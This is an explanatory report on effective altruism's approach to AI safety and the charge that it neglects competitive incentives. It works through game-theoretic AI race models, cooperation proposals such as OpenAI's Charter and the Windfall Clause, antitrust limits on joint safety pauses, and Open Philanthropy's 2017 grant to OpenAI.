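# Effective altruism's approach to AI safety and the charge that it ignores competitive incentives

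## Effective altruism, AI safety and the three criticisms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that took shape around 2009 to 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its members first focused on global poverty. Many later came to think that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and they have funded, staffed and shaped much of the technical research and policy work that aims to prevent this, known as AI safety. Critics, some of them effective altruists, say the movement's strategies take too little account of commercial and national competition, what politicians will agree to, and how institutions behave under pressure.

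### From charity evaluation to AI

The philosophical starting point is an argument that Peter Singer made in 1972. If it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, he argued, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to an AFP history of the movement in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which studies how much good individual charities do. Earlier evaluators had looked mostly at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. MacAskill records in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011,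 without adopting an official definition. The Centre's *What is effective altruism?* defines it, without mentioning any particular cause, as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer.

AI became a concern of effective altruism partly through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, perhaps decisively, in what people do now. Suppose a trillion people may live in the future, and a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In expectation the grant saves a million lives, far more than an ordinary health program. This reasoning favors work to prevent extinction in general, and the rationalists, an online community, pointed to AI in particular. Their central figure, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already arguing in the 2000s that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable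 than any person, might kill everyone. Many people belong to both movements, as The Standard notes, and both movements reason in probabilities and put preventing extinction among their highest priorities.

The largest EA-linked funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures is still its main funder. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, gives career advice and now sees AI as the main source of the world's most pressing problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the EA community as a whole.

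Many adherents went to work at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes this to a belief that AI could both advance humanity and do it great harm. The same article cites a 2024 survey of the movement, which found that about 70 percent of members leaned left, 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32. A group this small and uniform is an easy political target, but its makeup has no bearing on whether its strategies are sound.

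### Who speaks for "the EA approach"

Effective altruism (EA) has no leader or official spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism does not direct it. The Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he adds that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. Many people in AI safety never belonged to the movement, and a good number who did now say only that they work on AI safety. Some dropped the EA label because it would put off the allies they wanted. Others dropped it because of the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA and was later convicted of fraud.

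Anthropic is the hardest case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, disputes these remarks and points out that Daniela Amodei's husband is Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025. Hostile accounts tie Anthropic much more closely to EA. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo by a political adviser to President Trump names Dario Amodei among the people who built the EA network. Émile Torres, a philosopher who attacks the movement on quite different grounds, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization"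 in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

Marriages and old friendships show that people know one another, but they are weak evidence that a company decides anything on EA grounds. Critics who rely on such ties can apply the label very broadly. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, for example, links a leader of one nonprofit to the movement partly through his EA Forum account and a talk at an EA conference in 2016. Rejecting the label is not conclusive either, since someone can do so and still act on EA reasoning. The safest course is to ask who made each decision, whose money they used and what reasons they gave. A mistake by Anthropic's management is not automatically one by Coefficient Giving, and a mistake by either is not automatically one by the people who give a tenth of their salary to buy bed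 nets.

### The three criticisms

Each of the criticisms is a claim about the world, and each could turn out to be false.

The criticism about competition is that EA strategies underrate what companies and states gain by being ahead and lose by falling behind. This criticism would be mistaken if safety measures had stayed in place while rivals pulled ahead, or if the people who designed them had accounted for rivalry and turned out to be right.

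The political criticism is that the strategies require policies that governments will not deliver. This criticism would fail if legislatures passed measures close to what EA-backed groups had asked for and governments enforced them.

The institutional criticism is that the strategies rely on boards, written policies and expert advisers to work as designed even when people have financial and status incentives to act otherwise. It would be evidence against this criticism if a board stopped something very profitable and the decision held, but a board that has never faced such pressure provides no evidence either way.

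A plan that avoids one of these criticisms can run into another. Voluntary promises by companies are easy to obtain because no legislature has to approve them, but they leave the incentive to race unchanged. A binding treaty between the United States and China would change that incentive, but few things would be harder to get either government to accept. Much of the dispute is about whether there is an intermediate measure that would be strong enough to matter and still politically achievable.

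### The collective-action problem

Competition makes it hard for companies to be careful even when they would all prefer to be. In a collective-action problem, each party does better by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. Suppose two companies each have a new model nearly ready. Each can spend six months testing it or rush it out. The cells below show each company's payoff, in points that stand for everything it cares about: profit, influence and safety.

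| | Company B tests | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the table is symmetrical. Both rush and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had tested. The numbers are invented, but the result depends only on their order, and it doesn't require either company to be reckless or stupid.

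The table also shows how various remedies would work. If A makes a unilateral commitment to test whatever happens, B still gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing, so B rushes and A gets 0. If A makes a conditional commitment, to test if B tests and rush otherwise, B gets 3 by testing and 1 by rushing, so it tests. This works only if A can find out what B is doing and B believes that A will keep its promise. A government could instead fine any company that rushes, at a cost of 2 points. Rushing then brings 2 against a rival that tests and −1 against a rival that rushes, while testing brings 3 and 0, so both companies test. But if B is in a country where the fine does not apply, A tests and gets 0 while B rushes and gets 4, which is the outcome in the top right-hand corner of the table and the one that opponents of American AI regulation fear.

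Two companies that fear a catastrophe can still race as hard as two greedy ones if neither trusts the other to wait. Suppose both lose 2 further points whenever either rushes, because a disaster would hurt them both. A now prefers to test if B tests (3 against 2) but still prefers to rush if B rushes (−1 against −2). The table therefore has two stable outcomes, both companies testing or both rushing, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Formal models of AI races, which date from 2013, add more competitors and degrees of risk.

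### How strong a charge

"EA ignores competitive incentives" can mean three things of very different strength, and critics often slide between them.

Taken literally, the charge is that the planners never considered competition and reasoned as if one careful company would determine the outcome. This is the most damaging version and the easiest to refute, because a single serious discussion of racing from the period in question is enough. Researchers close to the movement were writing about AI races by 2013, so the charge is hard to sustain against EA in general, though it may still be true of a particular grant or plan.

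Underweighting is a more moderate charge, that the planners recognized the competitive incentives but underestimated their strength. They may have thought that rushing was only slightly more advantageous than testing, or that staff with good values would accept a worse outcome for years. Assessing this charge requires comparing what people expected at the time with what happened later, without treating every bad outcome as proof of a bad forecast.

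The mildest version of the charge is that effective altruists understood the problem well but had no workable remedy. This may be the truest version, but it is also the least specific to EA. A critic who makes it should name an available remedy that someone else would have chosen. If nobody had one, the charge is more about the difficulty of the problem than about EA.

### Critics who want opposite things

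Critics of EA's approach to competition disagree about what competition requires. One group says EA slows American firms in a race with China that they have to win. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, made this argument in August 2026 against a plan for an industry regulator that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won. In the table, this corresponds to a fine that only A pays. He also called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, collects these remarks.

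Members of this group disagree about how to win, though. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, criticizes Anthropic for campaigning to limit the sale of advanced chips to China and, he says, for casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yet chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and a movement that ignored national rivalry would have no reason to want them.

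Other critics say that EA started the race or sped it up. They point to Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI and to the founding of Anthropic by people close to the movement. A recent version of the complaint criticizes Anthropic directly, without mentioning EA. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, its retreat from unilateral promises to slow down or stop, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment reflects the reasoning that a safety-minded company must rush because a developer that falls behind has no say in how the technology turns out. Amodei answered with his own list, including support for a California safety law, a delayed model release and a refusal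 to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices. They show that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but they do not answer the objection that its presence at the frontier makes everyone else hurry.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They accept that long-term risks and future people matter, but they object to the method EA and longtermist writers use. They argue that these writers treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to align it with human values, which leaves citizens no chance to ask whether they want it or who should build it. They also argue that the probabilities in the calculations are expert opinions about an unprecedented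 event, unlike the frequencies of a coin toss. Finally, they object that a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by endless future generations, outweighs any present harm, including discrimination, the treatment of the workers who train AI, and the water that data centers use.

They also make a clever argument about incentives. Superintelligence is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. The company can look responsible by paying for research on the distant danger, while rules about discrimination or manipulation would cost it money this year. On this view, EA has misread commercial incentives in a way that neither Sacks nor Calvin has in mind, because its priorities are the ones that cost business the least.

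That argument works better against research grants than against regulation. Compulsory testing before release would cost companies a great deal, which is why Sacks objects to it. He and AlgorithmWatch therefore cannot both be right about how much concern about superintelligence costs the industry. AlgorithmWatch wrote in September 2025 that EA and longtermist ideas were compatible with the political activity of the current US administration, but a year later the Pentagon was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism".

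The mathematical objection has force against the trillion-person calculation, but the case for AI safety does not need that calculation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A chance that high would be among the most serious concerns for people alive today, even without counting future generations. Loi and his co-authors would reply that the survey only reports opinions. That is true, but the rival path to disaster they propose also rests on opinion. In it, human rights violations erode democracy until society can no longer coordinate against any threat. They call this path comparably plausible, and they concede that it would take empirical research to establish the bias they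 suspect, a neglect of dangers with long and complicated causes.

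## 2013 to 2020: race models and proposals for cooperation

Effective altruists had considered competition by 2013, contrary to the claim that they never did. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can build AI sooner by neglecting safety. It was published by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that Bostrom directed and where Toby Ord also worked. Shulman was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. A journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and the EA Forum's topic page *AI race* explains the model. It is harder to say whether these researchers understood competition well, and whether the remedies they and others proposed could have worked.

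### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team in the model has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, so every precaution sets a team back in the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much it minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their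 own, and teams that know everyone's.

The last case can be worked through with two teams, where the leader is ahead in capability by D. Since the score is capability minus safety, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than D below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking gives the second team a successful AI with probability just under s − D, while letting the leader win gives it a payoff of 1 − e with probability s. The second team therefore gains by undercutting when s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to es > D. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety at or below D/e. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can choose the maximum safety of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without printing the inequality.

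Suppose D is 0.2. At the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The second team then has no reason to undercut the leader. It could win with a safety just under 0.2, which is worth just under 0.2 to it, or let the leader win and get half of 0.4, which is also 0.2. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win. In the first two cases the leader would like to be more careful, but any extra precaution would let a less careful team win.

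The figures below come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas for the overall chance of disaster when capabilities are random. When µ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions. When µ is 2, capability counts for twice as much.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
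|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, as does a technology in which capability matters more than risk-taking. Adding teams increases the danger when teams know everyone's capability or no one's, not even their own. When each team knows only its own, the effect depends on µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and when µ is high, a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

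Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and µ, as the second and fourth rows show.

Based on these results, they recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging projects, and steering research toward methods where carelessness gives little advantage. They also consider having teams keep their capabilities secret, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

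The formula D/e can also support a very different strategy. Safety rises with the leader's advantage, so someone who thought a race was inevitable could conclude that a safety-minded company should try to get far ahead. But a company that enters the race and does not get far ahead adds another team and makes a close finish more likely. The model offers no way to predict whether a new company will get far ahead.

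The model also assumes that every team fears disaster equally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites the model, mentions a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the programs. A team that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to stop cutting precautions, however friendly it is toward its rivals.

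### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about describing AI development as a race. They treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, and argued that both can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. They did not deny that there was rivalry. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they asked the research community to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at a major conference on AI and ethics.

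Talk can cause a race under some payoffs but not others. In the first version of the two-company table, talk makes no difference because both companies rush anyway. In the version with a shared disaster, a speech can make one company rush by convincing it that its rival is rushing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that the contest between states is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first version of the table. They argue that racing is dangerous for whoever does it, that people overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. If they are right, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters a good deal, but if the gains from winning are as large as the advocates of racing believe, changing the vocabulary will have little effect.

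The people with most influence over the language of an AI race also had commercial reasons to ignore the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the same idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. Chatham House (2023) worried that governments might sidestep ethical rules altogether if they thought gaining an advantage was urgent enough.

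### Promises to assist and to share

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with a promise similar to Armstrong and colleagues' advice to merge teams. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

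In the 2013 model this would be a powerful remedy. Two teams would become one, and the leader in the example could raise its safety from 0.2 to 1. But the leader has to believe the promise while it is still deciding how much testing to do, and the Charter gives it little reason to. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify, and would have to do so when the prize it was giving up looked largest. The Charter gives outsiders no way to enforce the promise. It also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, which gives its staff a standing reason to stay in the race.

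OpenAI nevertheless relied on the promise publicly. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' earnings, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the company left the promise out of a new statement of principles in April 2026.

A cap on returns makes winning the race less valuable, and so would the Windfall Clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The donation would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent,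 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profits above 10 percent.

They give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on the band taxed at 1 percent and $464 billion on the band taxed at 20 percent, or $488 billion altogether. But they suppose that a company signing in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of ever earning that much. After discounting for time and for the likelihood of owing nothing, they put the expected cost of signing at only about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

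The same reasoning supports their legal argument. American courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could reasonably expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

The proposers of the windfall clause list four main purposes for it, which are to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, stabilize society and strengthen ethical norms. Slowing a race is not among them, and the proposers add only that sharing the gains internationally could make countries compete less bitterly for those gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) connected the clause to racing by adding it to the Armstrong model.

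The earlier example shows how the clause might help. With an enmity of 0.5, a successful winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5. Suppose the clause changes these to 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader's advantage is still 0.2, undercutting is now worthwhile only when the leader's safety is above 0.6, rather than 0.4. The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the losing company caring about the causes that receive the money.

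One of O'Keefe and colleagues' criteria for the clause is that companies that sign it must be able to keep up with companies that don't. But an investor choosing between two companies with equal prospects would still prefer the one that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a company might use accounting tricks or loopholes to avoid paying, or simply refuse to pay, and they concede that the clause probably cannot prevent refusal by itself.

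*The Windfall Clause* (2020) accepts that taxing the profits might be better. It argues for the clause because adopting it requires persuading individual companies, whereas a large tax reform requires political majorities, and because the clause could distribute money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way between taxes and voluntary giving.

### Five conditions for cooperation

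Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make it rational for a company to be careful on the understanding that others would be careful too. All three worked at OpenAI. They list five things that help:

- each company is confident that the others will cooperate;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not;
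- a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival;
- all of them do badly if nobody cooperates.

These correspond to a probability and the four payoffs in a table like the one for companies A and B. In the version where both companies lose 2 further points whenever either rushes, if A thinks B will test with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) from testing and 2p − (1 − p) from rushing. Testing is better when p is above one half. Now suppose an agreement compensates a company that tests while its rival rushes, so that it ends up with −1.5 instead of −2. Testing is then better when p is above one third. A modest change in payoffs can therefore make cooperation possible between companies that trust each other only a little. In the original version, without the shared disaster, rushing is better for A however likely B is to test.

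Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They expect all three to work less well for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of its harms would fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. National rules might drive developers abroad and lead countries to compete by regulating less.

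Their proposals were milder than this diagnosis. They suggested correcting false beliefs about AI risk and about how far companies' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. They acknowledged that, unlike in their model, real companies cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety without intending to, and often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. They also questioned whether being first would matter much, since companies that enter a market late often do better.

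Askell and colleagues want companies to be more transparent, while in the 2013 model information makes a race more dangerous. Both can be right because they concern different information. A company has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is three months behind, and a reason to wait if it knows the rival is still running its safety tests. A good agreement would reveal a company's precautions and conceal its progress, although in practice it is hard to show one without the other.

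### Reward and punishment

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues studied whether developers could police each other. They started from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where a race takes many rounds and a team either follows or ignores safety precautions in each. Precautions take time and money, so a team that ignores them moves faster, takes more of the market in every round and beats a careful team to the final prize, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The model is evolutionary, meaning teams tend to copy whatever has worked well for others.

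Suppose an unsafe team moves v times as fast as a safe one, and the final prize is large compared with earnings along the way. If the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3v), teams settle on safety without any help. If it is below 1 − 1/v, everyone in the model does better by ignoring precautions. Between these limits, everyone would gain from safety, but teams learn to be unsafe. When v is 2, this range runs from 50 to 83 percent.

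In many repeated games, players sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Han and colleagues found that this strategy does not help in their race model, probably because a team that cuts corners in the first round keeps its lead even if its rival cuts corners from the second round on. The conditional commitments in the two-company example therefore work only if a company discovers its rival's defection before the rival's lead becomes decisive.

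Han and colleagues then added teams that always take precautions and also slow down an unsafe rival, which slows them down somewhat too. A company could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. If the prize is large enough, a punishment that halts both the offender and the punisher makes safety the favored strategy throughout the problem range. Elsewhere, punishment can hold back innovation for no benefit. Rewarding careful teams, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, can make development both faster and safer in several scenarios, and it doesn't risk over-regulation in the same way.

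These results apply poorly to the catastrophes that effective altruists fear most, because the disaster in the model ruins only the team that caused it. That is why a 40 percent chance of disaster can be acceptable to society in the model when unsafe teams move twice as fast. The limits would be quite different if the disaster killed everyone. The model also assumes that strategies spread by imitation, which is less plausible among only a handful of companies.

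*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the general approach some support. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but added to a private risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe behavior to early habits, the opponent's choices, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk. Participants had much less at stake than a company does, but the result fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern about what people believe their rivals are doing.

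### What the models left out

By 2020 competition was a regular part of research on AI risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda aimed largely at technical researchers, lists unsafe development races among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. The race models had large gaps, though, and those gaps give critics of effective altruism a better case than the claim that nobody thought about racing.

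The 2013 model contains only developers. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the rationalist site LessWrong, a reader proposed adding a government regulator. Work from this period discusses states more in prose than in mathematical models. In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed national strategies, military uses and emerging markets among many separate competitions. A company might be willing to slow down in one of these while its government pushed it to hurry in another.

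Customers received more attention. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which people may discover that a team has ignored precautions and refuse to buy its products, leaving it with no income. Askell and colleagues discuss customers at length, mostly pessimistically.

They are more optimistic about employees, who had already shown at technology companies that they cared about the social effects of their work. Employees can press a company to be careful, but they can also leave and found a competitor. None of these models includes the possibility that people worried about safety will leave one team and start another.

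Investors are the most serious omission. Askell and colleagues mention them only as people who, like managers and staff, care about more than profit. In the Armstrong model, a careful team can be slow and still be in the race at the end. A real company has to raise money several times along the way, and if investors think it is falling behind, it may be unable to pay for its next training run or its safety research. The model by Han and colleagues comes closest to capturing this, since slower teams earn less in each round, but they never run out of money.

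These papers also left open who would enforce a promise. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership report on a workshop about AI races that Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI safety funder Jaan Tallinn attended. One danger participants identified was that developers would disregard safety agreements to move faster. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples of self-regulation. The nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. If that explanation is right, voluntary cooperation works best when a government can enforce it, which AI companies could not have arranged by themselves.

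### What antitrust law allows

Askell and colleagues note that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from colluding against consumers, but they leave open what it would mean for AI safety. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) addresses that question for the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

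A joint pause is awkward because delaying a product restricts output. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme under which developers would pause when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses four versions of it.

| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, since there is no agreement |
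| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails the tests | Considerable risk of automatic illegality |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor and pauses when it reports a failure anywhere | Risky, though a court might apply the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | No violation |

The legally safest version therefore leaves each company free to stop cooperating. A contract would give companies more assurance that their rivals will cooperate, but it carries the greatest legal risk.

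OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could count as an illegal restriction of output. He adds that the Charter is too vague for anyone to know when the promise would apply.

Most other cooperation on safety looks easier. Felstead thinks companies could probably test each other's models, report incidents to one another and build models together for safety research without serious legal trouble. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans would be legally riskier. Sharing release dates would also be risky under the 2013 model, because a company could use a rival's date to judge how close the race is.

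Felstead doubts that genuine safety work would often turn out to be illegal, but uncertainty about the law may still deter companies because an investigation or a private lawsuit is expensive. He suggests that Congress extend a 1993 statute on joint research so that it also protects short, reviewable safety pauses. Alternatively, Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, and use it to protect exchanges of information and assistance about dangerous models. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and a later administration could change the policy.

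## 2015 to 2022: funding OpenAI and founding Anthropic

While researchers were modeling AI races, many of the people who worried most about advanced AI chose to help the companies building it. They gave OpenAI money, advice and staff, and in 2021 some of them started Anthropic. Critics, who now include people who took part, say this made the race faster and more crowded.

### Influence from inside

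The argument for helping a leading company starts from the belief that someone will build advanced AI whatever the people worried about it do. Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, months before they co-founded OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Effective altruists added that the leading companies will decide how much testing to do, what to publish and what to tell governments. A few careful people inside such a company might therefore achieve more than they would by writing papers outside it, and a careful company might set norms that its rivals would copy.

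This reasoning assumes that each person speeds up AI development very little, because thousands of others are also speeding it up, and improves safety a lot, because hardly anyone else is working on it. Both assumptions can be true of an engineer who tests models for dangerous behavior, but they are less likely to be true of someone who leads the training of a company's biggest model or a funder who supplies a large part of its budget.

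Richard Ngo, who worked as a researcher at DeepMind and then OpenAI, adds that people who reason alike tend to make the same choice. If a hundred of them each help a company because they consider their own contribution negligible, the company gets help from all hundred. In *What just happened?* (2026), he therefore advises people to choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

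In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

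Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to work closely with companies that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. It expected close involvement to make safety research more respectable, improve careers in it, and teach Open Philanthropy about the field. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had once disagreed about whether to distribute AI as widely as possible, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

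Open Philanthropy's published reasoning does not discuss competition. It planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leader, and how far the two organizations agreed about risk. Its questions did not include whether its money and endorsement might speed OpenAI up or make DeepMind hurry. Open Philanthropy said it could not communicate its full thinking, so the omission does not prove that nobody considered the subject. But if competition had weighed heavily in the decision, a document about the advantages of joining one of two leading developers would probably have mentioned it. The omission is better evidence that effective altruists underweighted competition than anything in the research on race models.

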